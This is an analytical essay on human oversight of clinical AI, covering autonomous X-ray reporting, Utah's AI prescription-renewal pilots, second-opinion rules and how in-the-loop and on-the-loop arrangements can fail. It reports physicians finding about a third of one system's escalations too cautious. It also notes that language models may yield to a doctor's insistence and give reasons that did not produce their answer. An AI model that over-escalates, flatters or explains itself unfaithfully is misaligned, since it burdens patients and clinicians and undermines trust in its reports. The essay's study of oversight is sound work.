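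ChestLink, chest X-ray software made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report X-rays without a radiologist when it rates them as normal with high confidence. Radiologists report the rest. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested the software on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals and found that it would have cleared 130 X-rays without a radiologist. Of these, 120 were normal and ten were abnormal, including one with a critical finding.

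The radiologists' original reports had missed far more, identifying about 72 percent of the abnormal X-rays against the software's 99 percent. That comparison makes the software look better than it is, because it only had to pass an X-ray to a human to count as having caught the problem, and it also passed on nearly three-quarters of the normal ones. Still, the result is a reasonable argument for letting the software clear a small share of X-rays, since human readers also make mistakes. But the software releases only normal reports, so every serious error it makes alone is a missed finding, like the nodule in the 61-year-old woman's scan. Such errors are hard to detect because nothing in a normal report prompts anyone to check it.

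### Prescription renewal in Utah

Pilot programmes in Utah let AI authorise treatment. In one, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has written. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label or pill bottle, and answer questions about side effects, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. The software checks their answers against an electronic prescription network and can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

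The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) moves physicians from in the loop to on the loop while the software keeps doing the same task. For the first 250 patients, physicians check prescription renewals before these go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals itself and physicians review every decision afterwards. In the third phase, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

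The state later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must approve the change of phase. This is a considerable improvement, because the original list had 192 entries and 250 cases would have averaged little more than one per entry. Still, 250 cases are too few to reliably detect rare errors. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

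The pilot went live in January 2026. About three months later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that the pilot was still in phase one and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results after five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the rest. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 percent. They considered 31 percent of the escalations too cautious.

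For every 1,000 requests, these figures imply about 65 renewals that a physician would have held back for more information. In phase two, all 65 would go to a pharmacy before a physician saw them. Many may be harmless. The State of Utah told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and Doctronic rated the disagreements as minor to moderate at worst in its own analyses. But the physicians judged each case from the information the AI had collected, so their agreement can't show how often the AI missed a symptom that a doctor would have asked about.

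The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that every refill requires clinical reassessment, and warned that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in phase one. This addresses the board's concern for patients using the system at the time, but not for those in later phases, when a physician reviews renewals after they have gone out or doesn't review them.

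A pharmacist is still between the software and the patient in every phase. Renewals arrive labelled as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can refer any of them to a Doctronic physician. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy designs the pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible, so nobody expects pharmacists to repeat the clinical assessment.

After the board's protest, the state kept the programme but removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the office. That month Utah also announced further pilots. One, from August AI, covers refills and likewise begins with review before release, then moves to retroactive review in later phases, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

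Another, from Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals. Its AI examines photographs of a patient's face, scores the acne and writes a new prescription for a cream or gel. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release, check those for the next 400 weekly after release, and check at least 10 percent a month after that. The likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a weekly review could usually catch a poor choice before it did lasting damage. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list, because a patient who should have stopped taking it could have a serious bleed within days.

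| System | What a clinician reviews before release | What a clinician reviews afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR retinal screening | No results | Eye specialists examine the patients it refers |
| ChestLink X-ray reporting | All X-rays except those it confidently clears | Whatever the hospital chooses to audit |
| Doctronic, phase one | All renewals | Not needed for release |
| Doctronic, phase two | Escalated cases only | All decisions for the next 1,000 patients |
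| Doctronic, phase three | Escalated cases only | 5 to 10 percent of renewals a month |
| Nolla, first 100 patients | All prescriptions | Not needed for release |
| Nolla, next 400 patients | Escalated cases only | All prescriptions, weekly |
| Nolla, later patients | Escalated cases only | At least 10 percent a month |

### Later approval is still approval

The San Diego team calls on-the-loop supervision "asynchronous", meaning that the human and the AI work at different times. Google researchers use the same word for an arrangement that keeps the physician in the loop. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients by text but is told not to give them individual medical advice. It writes a case summary, a proposed diagnosis and management plan, and a draft message to the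 patient. A primary-care physician later reads these, edits them if necessary, and decides whether the patient should receive the advice.

The researchers compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians who worked under the same restriction, one of primary-care physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In the randomised, blinded study, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Evaluators rated g-AMIE higher than both groups for its interviews, summaries and proposed plans, and the final decisions were also better when the supervising physician worked from its material. Supervision took less time than full consultations had in earlier research. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison probably underestimated the clinicians, who don't normally interview a patient while withholding all advice.

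In this study the physician might approve the plan hours after the conversation, but the patient receives no diagnosis or treatment advice until then. In phase two of the Utah pilot, the patient gets the medicine even if the physician does nothing. A hospital that wants to know whether its reviewers are in or on the loop should therefore ask what happens when they are away, not how long they take to respond.

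Delay has its own risks. A patient with chest pain can't wait until evening for a reply, so g-AMIE would need some way to recognise an emergency and summon help at once. The physician also can't control the interview while it is happening, and can base approval only on what the chatbot asked. In that respect, the physician depends on the AI much as Utah's reviewers do.

### Passing control back and forth

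In the arrangements described so far, the person keeps one role throughout a task. Methnani and colleagues propose variable autonomy, in which control passes between human and machine while the system is running. Designers have to decide which powers can be transferred, who may transfer them and what triggers a transfer. In some systems only the human can take or return control, while in mixed-initiative systems the machine can also start a transfer.

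The Utah pilots work partly like this, although the state doesn't use the term. The software hands a case to a physician if the records conflict or the patient reports a worrying symptom, and the patient can ask for a human at any point. In the pilots that diagnose and treat, such as Nolla's, a critical failure or severe adverse event returns every case to physician review.

Control can also pass to the machine. Hobbs and Li describe a collision-avoidance system on F-16 fighter jets that monitors the aircraft's path and takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It waits until after a pilot would normally have acted, so that it doesn't interfere with deliberate low flying, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. They credit it with saving 13 pilots. Some insulin pumps similarly suspend delivery when the wearer's glucose is falling towards a dangerous level. Both systems make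 one simple, predictable intervention, which makes them much easier to trust than a machine that might take over for reasons its user can't follow.

A transfer to a human is harder to arrange. Methnani and colleagues say the person must be capable, available and authorised, and the system must allow for nobody answering. For instance, an automated insulin pump that loses its glucose sensor can fall back on a preset rate while the wearer sleeps. The person taking over also needs enough information to understand the problem quickly, but not so much that it overwhelms them. A system that works alone for months and then hands over its hardest case recreates the out-of-the-loop problem. The navigation experiment suggests that people should regularly make some of the decisions so that they stay in practice.

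Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy makes it easier to hold people accountable, because designers must specify in advance who takes over what and when. Their main example is a dispute over credit-card limits, and they leave quantitative testing to future work. The argument seems sound for a hospital that assigns and staffs these roles, but a handover rule that sends alerts to an overworked doctor would formally meet the design and achieve very little.

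### Where the human is out of the loop

Full automation can be sensible. Methnani and colleagues consider it appropriate where people lack the knowledge or speed to respond, as when a car brakes to avoid a collision. Hobbs and Li consider it appropriate where regular contact with an operator is impossible. Neither condition applies to prescription refills, where the usual reason for removing the human is to save clinicians' time.

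The boundary between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is harder to define. The San Diego team avoids the term "out of the loop" and calls its most independent arrangement "automated", though staff still monitor the system's safety and resolve the cases it escalates. Human Rights Watch applied a stricter standard, counting a weapon as out of the loop if its supervision was only nominal.

For a patient, the practical boundary is whether anyone will see the output in time to change what happens to them. By that test, when the retinal software clears a person, no human is in or on the loop for that result, even if the manufacturer studies the software's overall accuracy. In phase three of the Doctronic pilot, a routine renewal has a 5–10% chance of being reviewed, and a patient with a 30-day supply may have finished it before the review happens. The programme as a whole has humans on the loop,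 but no physician watches most individual renewals. Each renewal still carries a licensed physician's name, so the patient cannot tell from the prescription whether a physician read it.

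## What does "human-AI collaboration" claim that the loop terms do not?

The loop terms describe when a person can approve or stop what software does. "Human-AI collaboration" describes people and AI as working together, but doesn't specify who has the final say. The term fits every phase of the Utah prescribing pilot, although physicians have much less control over renewals in the third phase than in the first.

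Writers disagree about how the terms relate. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, define collaboration as a process in which humans and AI work towards a common goal, and treat human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop as two ways of organising it. They acknowledge that the field has no unified definition. In the earlier work they describe, Kumar and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" for the whole field, while Miedema and colleagues call a system "collaborative" only if people and AI interact in complex ways. Miedema and colleagues call software that aids a human decision-maker "supportive", which excludes much clinical decision support from collaboration.

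### What researchers count as collaboration

Health researchers tend to use the term broadly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied and how, without combining the results into a single estimate. It covers empirical studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. The searches returned 17,463 records, and 140 studies met the review's criteria.

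The review counts any arrangement in which humans and AI "jointly contribute to a healthcare task", and excludes AI that works without human input. Strong and colleagues group these arrangements into three broad modes. In the first, AI is an assistant or second reader, as when software helps a trainee find hip fractures on X-rays. In the second, AI sorts or allocates the work. Scaraggi and colleagues describe one such system, CoDoC, which uses a diagnostic model's confidence score to decide whether to rely on the model's reading of an image or hand the case to a clinician. In the third, which the review calls propose-and-verify, AI produces a draft and a person corrects and signs it.

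Clinicians have very different powers in these modes. A trainee with a second reader looks at every X-ray, but a clinician working with CoDoC may never see the images for which the system relies on the model. For those patients, the "collaboration" is someone's decision that no clinician needed to look at the image.

Strong and colleagues found that 121 of the 140 studies, about 86 percent, reported positive results. Their counts for each kind of task overlap slightly because some studies covered more than one.

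| Task | Studies | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 88 | 75 | 11 | 2 |
| Treatment decisions and planning | 26 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Screening and triage | 20 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Administration and documentation | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The review warns against reading the 86 percent as a success rate for human-AI teams. A study counted as positive if it had a good result on whatever it measured, which could be accuracy, speed or user acceptance. A survey in which doctors liked a note-taking tool would therefore count the same as an experiment in which software helped them find more cancers. Fifty-four of the studies didn't compare people working with AI to people working without it. Many took place in controlled settings, and few followed what happened to patients. Even among the 26 treatment studies, only four used patients' clinical outcomes to define success.

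Strong and colleagues also didn't formally assess the studies for bias, and they think the literature probably over-represents positive findings. Counting only the studies that compared people with and without AI barely changes the result (76 of 87 were positive) and doesn't solve the other problems. The figure shows that researchers usually report something good about these systems, but finding out whether a clinician and an AI together do better than either alone needs trials designed to test that.

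The review also distinguishes signing off a draft from sharing a judgement. In all 11 administrative studies, AI produced a draft, such as a billing code or a clinical note, and a person checked and authorised it. Strong and colleagues say that these people were not working with the AI towards a diagnosis, and that researchers shouldn't treat the results as comparable with those of diagnostic studies. Checking drafts has its own risks, including unmeasured extra work and people gradually checking less actively.

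In the missed-nodule case, the radiologist's work followed the propose-and-verify pattern, but the draft contained a diagnosis. Correcting the code is all a billing specialist needs to do. A radiologist also has to judge the diagnosis, and one who corrects only the wording leaves that judgement to the software.

### Contributors or partners?

"Collaboration" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, people and AI collaborate if both contribute to the result, which is all that the review's definition requires. This requirement is very easy to meet, since even a thermometer contributes to a diagnosis of fever. In the strong sense, collaborators are partners who share a goal and answer to each other for their parts in reaching it, as a surgeon and an anaesthetist do.

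Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, distinguish cooperation, in which people pursue a shared goal, as a surgical team does, from coordination, in which people adjust to each other so that each can pursue their own goal, as drivers do in traffic. They leave open whether machines have goals. If machines have none, humans and machines do not cooperate, and an AI cannot simply take the place of a colleague.

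In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman gave a more demanding account, in which each participant responds to the other's intentions and actions and is committed both to the joint activity and to supporting the other's efforts in it. For example, two people singing a duet listen to each other, both want the duet to go well, and would help if the other lost their place.

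The thyroid tool that flagged a benign-looking nodule fails this test completely. It calculates the same score whatever the endocrinologist intends, and can't help if the endocrinologist gets into difficulty. A conversational system such as Google's g-AMIE does better, because it can adapt its questions to what someone says. An AI agent that plans a patient's tests and revises the plan when the doctor has already ordered a scan would also behave much as Bratman requires. It is harder to say whether such an agent has intentions or is committed to anything. A philosopher who defines intentions by what they lead a system to do may call current agents cooperative, but one who thinks a partner must care whether the patient recovers will not.

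Mutual answerability is easier to assess, because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the software. A surgeon can demand an explanation from an anaesthetist, and either can report the other to a regulator. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI cannot have duties, so it has no obligation to explain itself even when it can produce an explanation. Current systems are therefore not partners in the strong sense, though they can be collaborators in the weak sense and some behave cooperatively.

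A system can be good to work with without being a partner. Engineers who design human-machine teams often set a more modest requirement, that the system make its status visible, behave predictably and accept direction. A hospital can test for all of this without deciding whether the software has goals.

### What a doctor owes a second opinion

The most developed proposal for having AI do a colleague's job without giving it a colleague's status concerns second opinions. Patients ask for these when they doubt a diagnosis, doctors ask for them when unsure, and some programmes, such as German breast cancer screening, require them. For Kempt and Nagel, two doctors who assess the same patient are peers. If they disagree, the doctor in charge should become less confident and may not dismiss the other's view without a reason. The two can then compare reasons until one persuades the other or they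 agree that they need more evidence.

Kempt and Nagel argue that a doctor can't settle a disagreement with an AI in this way. The doctor can give reasons, but the system responds only to data. Some techniques show which features of a scan most influenced the output. These help somewhat, but the doctor still has to work out what the features mean medically. The doctor must therefore either accept a diagnosis they can't confirm or reject it without being able to explain what is wrong with it.

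Kempt and Nagel's solution is the "rule of disagreement". The doctor makes a diagnosis and the AI then gives its own. If the two match, the doctor can go ahead, but if they conflict, another physician must give an opinion. They compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with a diagnosis and dies before explaining why. The doctor in charge shouldn't simply adopt the dead colleague's view, since nobody is left to defend it or take responsibility for it.

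This differs from approving an output in two ways. First, the doctor forms a view before consulting the machine instead of starting from its answer. Second, a doctor who has doubts brings in a colleague, whereas an approver must decide alone whether to override the machine. Under the rule, the endocrinologist in the thyroid case would have asked another doctor to look at the flagged scan.

However, doctors can easily reverse the order of the two opinions. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel foresee doctors consulting the AI first and then working backwards to a diagnosis that fits. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has proposed a diagnosis, together with an appeal to professional ethics. The software is probably more reliable than the appeal when doctors are busy, although a doctor could still enter a careless guess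 to see the AI's answer.

The claim that AI doesn't respond to reasons also needs updating. It fits software that scores images, but a doctor can now tell a language model about a patient's earlier surgery and get back a revised diagnosis with an argument for it. Scaraggi and colleagues describe a study by Everett and colleagues in which physicians saw such a model's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. In both versions, the system then set out where the two analyses agreed and differed. This is much closer to a discussion between colleagues, but it is still a weaker check, since a model may change its answer merely because the doctor insists, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer.

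Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that the rule gives too much weight to agreement. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. If the AI's hidden reasoning is a problem when it disagrees, it is also a problem when it agrees. Jongsma and Sand conclude that the rule would have to require another physician whether the AI agrees or disagrees. This would remove the expected time savings, which they see as a possible reason to reject the rule.

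Their objection applies to the missed nodule. The software and the radiologist agreed that nothing was suspicious, so the rule would not have required another reader. How often both miss a nodule depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose 50 patients have a nodule that matters, and the radiologist and the software each miss ten. If their errors are independent, they will both miss about two. If both tend to miss the same faint nodules, they could miss the same ten. A radiologist who reads the software's draft before looking at the images makes shared errors more likely.

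Still, agreement between two fairly independent readers is good evidence, and bringing in a third reader every time seems excessive. A hospital could instead have another radiologist re-read a random sample of the cases in which the first radiologist and the software agreed. This would take far less work and would reveal whether they shared a blind spot, but it would help only the patients whose scans were in the sample.

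Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, add that some conflicts aren't disagreements. They imagine a physician using software to help detect breast cancer. With one patient, the physician copies the treatment history wrongly. With another, the software misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in someone who has no symptoms. These are a mistake and a malfunction, and should be corrected. With a third patient, the software finds early cancer where the physician sees none, and the physician can understand how the software reached that result. Here the physician may overrule the software but owes a reason, even if he or she is willing to take full responsibility for being wrong.

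### Does someone have to win?

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) argue that much of this debate wrongly treats disagreement as a contest. They describe a hypothetical 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, who can see that the patient is stable and has heard the patient's fears about bleeding, prefers to monitor the clot without treating it.

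Asking another doctor may take too long in such a case, and that doctor might recommend a third option. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker could instead treat the disagreement as a sign of real uncertainty. Dr Parker's judgement and the software's output are based on partly different evidence and may give different weight to the risks, so Dr Parker could gather more information, repeat a test or choose a shorter course of the drug. Good colleagues often work this way, and Pozzi and colleagues see no need to decide whether Dr Parker or the software has more authority.

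Their example is more realistic than a choice between "cancer" and "no cancer", but it makes compromise look easier than it is. A short course of blood thinners still carries some risk of bleeding and may protect the patient less well than a full one. Dr Parker needs a medical reason for choosing it, beyond the fact that it falls between two opinions. Pozzi and colleagues also reject any standard procedure for all disagreements. That leaves a junior doctor on a night shift with little guidance, whereas under the rule of disagreement the doctor at least knows whom to call when there is time.

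Clinicians disagree about how much weight an AI's opinion deserves. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting melanoma, some participants compared AI to a more expert colleague, and others to a peer or a "less expert colleague". Two doctors could therefore follow the same procedure for second opinions and respond very differently to the same output.

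### One decision-maker or two?

The rule of disagreement assumes that the doctor's opinion and the software's are separate and can be compared. The anthropologist Roanne van Voorst doubts that clinicians work this way. *Redefining intelligence* draws on van Voorst's interviews and observations in two Dutch and two Estonian hospitals.

A Dutch dermatologist showed van Voorst software that estimates the risk of skin cancer from photographs of moles. It rarely missed a cancer but often raised false alarms. Its engineers had praised the clear guidance its numbers and colours gave, but the dermatologist treated a very high score as the start of his own work. After seeing one such score, he zoomed in on the photograph and said that something was off and he wanted to see the patient, though he couldn't explain exactly why. Another dermatologist called the software her "thinking buddy".

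Van Voorst calls this "collaborative tinkering". Earlier researchers had used "tinkering" for the way care workers experiment and adjust until they find what suits a particular patient. One of them, Jeannette Pols, found that nurses who monitored patients remotely developed a "mechanical sixth sense". They learned to sense trouble from the data instead of from signs they might have noticed on a home visit, such as a week's dirty dishes. Van Voorst extends the idea to the algorithm, arguing that clinician and software keep adjusting to each other and make the decision as a single hybrid decision-maker. On this view, either would probably have decided differently alone, and it is very hard to say afterwards what each contributed.

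Van Voorst therefore objects to rules built around a single human overseer, in which a computer calculates and a person then checks the result from outside. In the Dutch hospitals, the person was never fully outside, because the software had already become part of how they thought.

The Estonian fieldwork found a more worrying problem in a laboratory where AI searched blood samples for patterns linked to rare diseases. The staff said that humans should oversee AI, but they treated its results as facts from which to start new research. The head of the department laughed at the idea that the AI could make a mistake. When van Voorst asked whether someone should oversee it, a member of staff asked how that could be possible, since she had no idea what exactly the AI did. A drug company had funded the programmer and asked for an algorithm that detected diseases for which it had, or was developing,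 treatments. The clinicians seemed either not to know this or to have forgotten it.

This case strongly supports the objection, because the rules would assign oversight to people who couldn't provide it. Van Voorst wants regulators to say so openly and work out who should provide it instead. The evidence is limited, though, because Van Voorst attended only one brief meeting about the AI's results there. Van Voorst also concedes that comparing these staff with the Dutch dermatologists isn't quite fair, since the staff rarely saw patients.

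The Dutch case supports the objection less well. The dermatologist doubted a score, looked again and asked to see the patient, which is what a good overseer should do. The influence was also unequal, because the software affected his thinking during the consultation, while his feedback could only improve its later results. And even if nobody can work out where a decision came from, one person may still have the authority to make it, just as a doctor persuaded by a colleague still decides what to prescribe.

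### The argument over the word

Critics can object that "collaboration" makes a tool sound like a colleague. People trust colleagues partly because colleagues have duties to the patient and can defend their views, and the word encourages the same trust in software that has no such duties. Kempt and colleagues compare a system that merely detects patterns to a parrot. Nobody can disagree with a parrot, because it doesn't understand the sentence it repeats. They also warn of "shadow expertise", in which doctors feel they must defend their judgement against a competitor that cannot take responsibility for its own errors. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that even "disagreement" may suggest too much, and explain that they don't mean to call AI systems full agents.

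The word "collaboration" also leaves unclear who has authority. If a hospital's policy says that nurses "collaborate with AI" to set insulin doses, a nurse can't tell from it whether a new dose needs approval or is already being given. The word also leaves out the people behind the software. One Estonian clinician described the AI as an extension of the staff's own brains, although a drug company had helped to choose what the AI looked for.

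Defenders of "collaboration" can reply that the language of oversight is misleading too, because it suggests that the clinician's judgement forms independently of the tool. One study in Strong and colleagues' review tested software that turns about an hour of a newborn's brain recording into roughly five seconds of sound, adjusting the playback to draw attention to the parts that matter. A clinician then listens for seizures and makes the final judgement, but the software has shaped everything they hear. Calling this "oversight" would miss most of what the software does, since it offers no finished diagnosis to check. Kempt and colleagues, despite the parrot comparison, also think that "tool" understates the role of a system that does most of the cognitive work.

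The reply is right about influence, but influence doesn't make something a partner. Textbooks and laboratory reference ranges also shape how doctors think, and they aren't considered partners. "Collaboration" is harmless in its weak sense if the hospital also says who forms a view first, whose decision takes effect and what happens when the two conflict. In the missed-nodule case, the hospital would have had to say that the software drafts the report, the radiologist may read the draft before studying the images, and one signature releases the report without a second reader. A manager who had to write that down might have noticed the risk before the patient's first scan.

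## How can one system be described by all three terms?

Suppose a hospital buys one software package for its chest X-rays. The software releases normal reports on its own when its confidence is high. For the remaining X-rays, it drafts reports for a radiologist to sign, and it answers the radiologist's questions about the patient's earlier scans. The safety officer calls this human-on-the-loop because staff audit the reports that the software releases. The head of radiology calls it human-in-the-loop because a radiologist signs the drafts, and the vendor advertises it as human-AI collaboration. Each term accurately describes part of the system.

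One reason is that the system does several jobs, and the right term depends on the job. Crootof and colleagues made this point with lifts, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) makes it with a self-driving car. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, which they must confirm, and on the loop for the route, which they can only override. In an emergency the car brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, so the driver can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

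The labels can conflict over a single job because writers define them by different features. Imagine a radiologist who can release or block a draft report but cannot edit it. Baum and Laux would place this radiologist in the loop, because no report takes effect without the radiologist's approval. They compare a required approval to a gate and a power of veto to a switch. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, instead consider how much the person's answer can change the outcome. They would place the same radiologist on the loop, because they class a setup in which a person can only stop the machine or let it finish as "trivial monitoring", a form of human-on-the-loop. In an "endpoint action", the person makes one real choice at the end, such as picking one of several routes proposed by a navigation program. In an "involved interaction", the person and the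 machine pass the work back and forth, possibly many times.

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) warn in *Preposition Salad* that such inconsistent terms leave people confused about what kind of oversight is intended. To know what it is buying, a hospital has to ask how the oversight works.

### Six questions

The answers to six questions describe an arrangement more precisely than any of the three terms. The table gives the answers each term implies under the most common definitions.

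| Question | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Human-AI collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts? | Either | Usually the AI | Either |
| What is the default action if the person does nothing? | Nothing takes effect | The AI's action stands | Not specified |
| Does review come before or after the effect? | Before | After, or just before if there is time for a veto | Not specified |
| What share of cases does a person see? | All | Anything from all to a small sample | Not specified |
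| Does the person judge before seeing the AI output? | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who can stop the system? | The reviewer can stop an output, but often not the system | The supervisor, at least in theory | Not specified |

"Human-AI collaboration" does not specify any of the six answers, so it can be used alongside either of the other terms. A system can be human-in-the-loop for one task and human-on-the-loop for another, but it cannot be both for the same task, where the default action determines which term applies. None of the three terms specifies whether the person forms a view before seeing the AI's answer.

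In the missed-nodule case, only the fifth answer, that the radiologist began from the software's draft, suggests what may have gone wrong. The other answers all sound safe: software started the report, nothing entered the record without a signature, and the radiologist reviewed every scan before release.

*Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) surveys 405 papers on decision software for clinicians and describes eight dimensions on which arrangements differ. Several correspond to the six questions. For example, "control relations" covers whether a person authorises a decision, can override it, or only receives it. Two others add how much information the person and the software share and how easily either can get more. A radiologist who can open the patient's old scans may catch an error that is invisible in the current image. The survey can't show which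 dimensions matter most to patients, because only 31 of the papers tested software on new cases in a real clinical setting.

### One set of X-rays, several arrangements

A worked example with invented figures shows how much the answers can matter. A hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 50 show disease. The AI flags 45 of the 50. A human reader working alone finds 80 percent of diseased cases, or 40. The example assumes, for simplicity, that the reader never rejects a correct flag from the AI.

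| Arrangement | Usual label | Diseased cases still missed |
|---|---|---|
| The reader works alone | None | 10 |
| The AI works alone | Human-out-of-the-loop | 5 |
| The reader reviews every AI output and finds 80 percent of the AI's misses | Human-in-the-loop | 1 |
| The reader reviews every AI output but finds only 30 percent of the AI's misses | Human-in-the-loop | 3.5 |
| The reader audits a random 10 percent after release | Human-on-the-loop | About 4.6 |
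| The reader judges every X-ray first, then sees the AI output | Human-in-the-loop or collaboration | 1, if errors are independent |

When the reader reviews every output, the only errors that can remain are the AI's five misses. A reader who examines these as carefully as any other X-ray finds four of them. But the AI has marked all five as clear, and a reader who trusts it may only glance at them. If the reader's success rate on those five falls to 30 percent, the reader misses 3.5 of them on average.

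A random audit of 10 percent includes, on average, 0.5 of the 5 missed cases. The reader recognises 80 percent of the missed cases in the audit, so on average 0.4 are corrected and 4.6 are not. Even the patients whose reports are corrected receive a wrong report first.

If the reader judges first, the reader misses ten diseased cases. If the AI's errors are independent of the reader's, the AI misses a tenth of those, so one case goes undetected. But if the reader and the AI tend to miss the same faint shadows, the AI's five misses could all be among the reader's ten, and five cases would go undetected.

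The two versions in which a person reviews every output have the same label but differ by 2.5 missed cases, while the worse version differs from the on-the-loop audit by only 1.1. Here, the order of the two readings and the share of cases a person sees matter more than the label.

It also matters which cases the person sees. A reader who checked only the X-rays the AI flagged would find none of its five misses, even though the hospital could truthfully say that a human confirms every positive finding. Suppose instead that the software sends the reader the 100 X-rays with the lowest confidence scores, and that these include four of the five misses. The reader would find 3.2 of the four on average, leaving 1.8 of the five undetected, for the same work as the random audit. This works only if the software gives low confidence scores to the cases it gets wrong.

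Assuming that readers accept every correct flag makes any arrangement in which a person can overrule the AI look better than it is. When the reader judges first, the AI flags nine diseased cases that the reader has just called clear. To accept all nine, the reader has to admit nine mistakes and tell them apart from the AI's false alarms. If the reader wrongly dismisses three, the total missed rises from one to four, which is worse than the careless reviewer's 3.5. So a hospital that asks readers to judge first also needs a fair way to settle disagreements.

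### Triage and the AI that watches the clinician

Two hypothetical arrangements are harder to classify. In the first, a hospital that has had two radiologists read each X-ray separately installs software that selects which X-rays get a second reader. A radiologist still reads every X-ray and signs every report, so the hospital can say that a human is in the loop.

That is true of the report but not of the decision to skip the second reader. The software makes that decision, which takes effect unless someone objects, and nobody reviews it for the individual patient. With the invented figures, two independent readers would both miss two of the 50 diseased cases. With triage, the 45 cases that the software flags still get two readers, who both miss 1.8 on average. The other five get one reader, who misses one. The total number of missed cases rises from 2 to 2.8, and the hospital avoids most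 of its second readings.

That could be a good trade-off, but someone should choose it knowingly. Baum and Laux use the term "anticipatory human-on-the-loop" for people who set a system's limits in advance. A committee that chooses the triage threshold would fit this category if it also studied the results and revised the threshold. If it never reviewed the results, it would only have helped design the system.

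In the second arrangement, the radiologist reads the X-ray and writes a report before seeing any output from the software, which sends an alert only if it finds something the report leaves out. The report stands unless there is an alert, so the software acts as the supervisor. None of the three terms allows for this, because they all assume that the human supervises the machine. With the invented figures, the software would catch nine of the radiologist's ten misses, again leaving one missed case if the radiologist accepted every correct alert.

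The sixth question matters more here. A radiologist who can dismiss an alert is still in charge. If the software can hold the report until a second radiologist has reviewed the case, it has a power that hospitals usually give to senior staff, and someone has to be able to switch it off if it starts holding every report.

Judging first also doesn't guarantee independent judgement. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, the clinician has learned to judge danger in the terms of the system's models, and still does so when overriding an alert. They call this hybrid intelligence, and their test for it is whether the person could have formed the same judgement without the system. In their contrasting example, a radiologist weighs an AI's flags on a mammogram against the image and the patient's history, so there are two separate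 judgements. After five years of corrections, the radiologist in the second arrangement might search mainly where they have learned from the software to look. The radiologist's errors would then overlap more with the software's, and the number that both miss would rise from one towards five.

### Sorting arrangements by who leads

Some researchers prefer to classify arrangements by who is in control. Patil, Sharma and Mahdavi argue in a 2025 literature review that "human-in-the-loop" now covers so many arrangements that it hides more than it explains. Like Natarajan and colleagues, they keep the term for AI-led systems and use "AI-in-the-loop" for human-led ones. They add a third type, hybrid intelligence, for creative partnerships such as designing a product with generative AI. They say a field's main aim strongly influences which type it chooses: AI-led systems for efficiency, human-led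 ones for accountability, and hybrids for creativity.

*Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026), a framework for managers, makes a similar division. In a "centaur", the human leads and AI helps. In a "minotaur", the AI drives the work, and people remain to oversee it, handle exceptions, provide legitimacy or override it as a last resort. Between these is a shared mandate, in which the human and the AI influence each other. At the two ends of the spectrum, the organisation deliberately excludes either the AI or the human because including them would make the outcome worse.

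"Who leads?" is a good question to ask a hospital, and both schemes expose confusion over the phrase "human in the loop". In these schemes it means that the AI leads, while in AMIA's diagram it means that a person approves each action. A doctor who hears the phrase could expect to be the backup or to have the final say.

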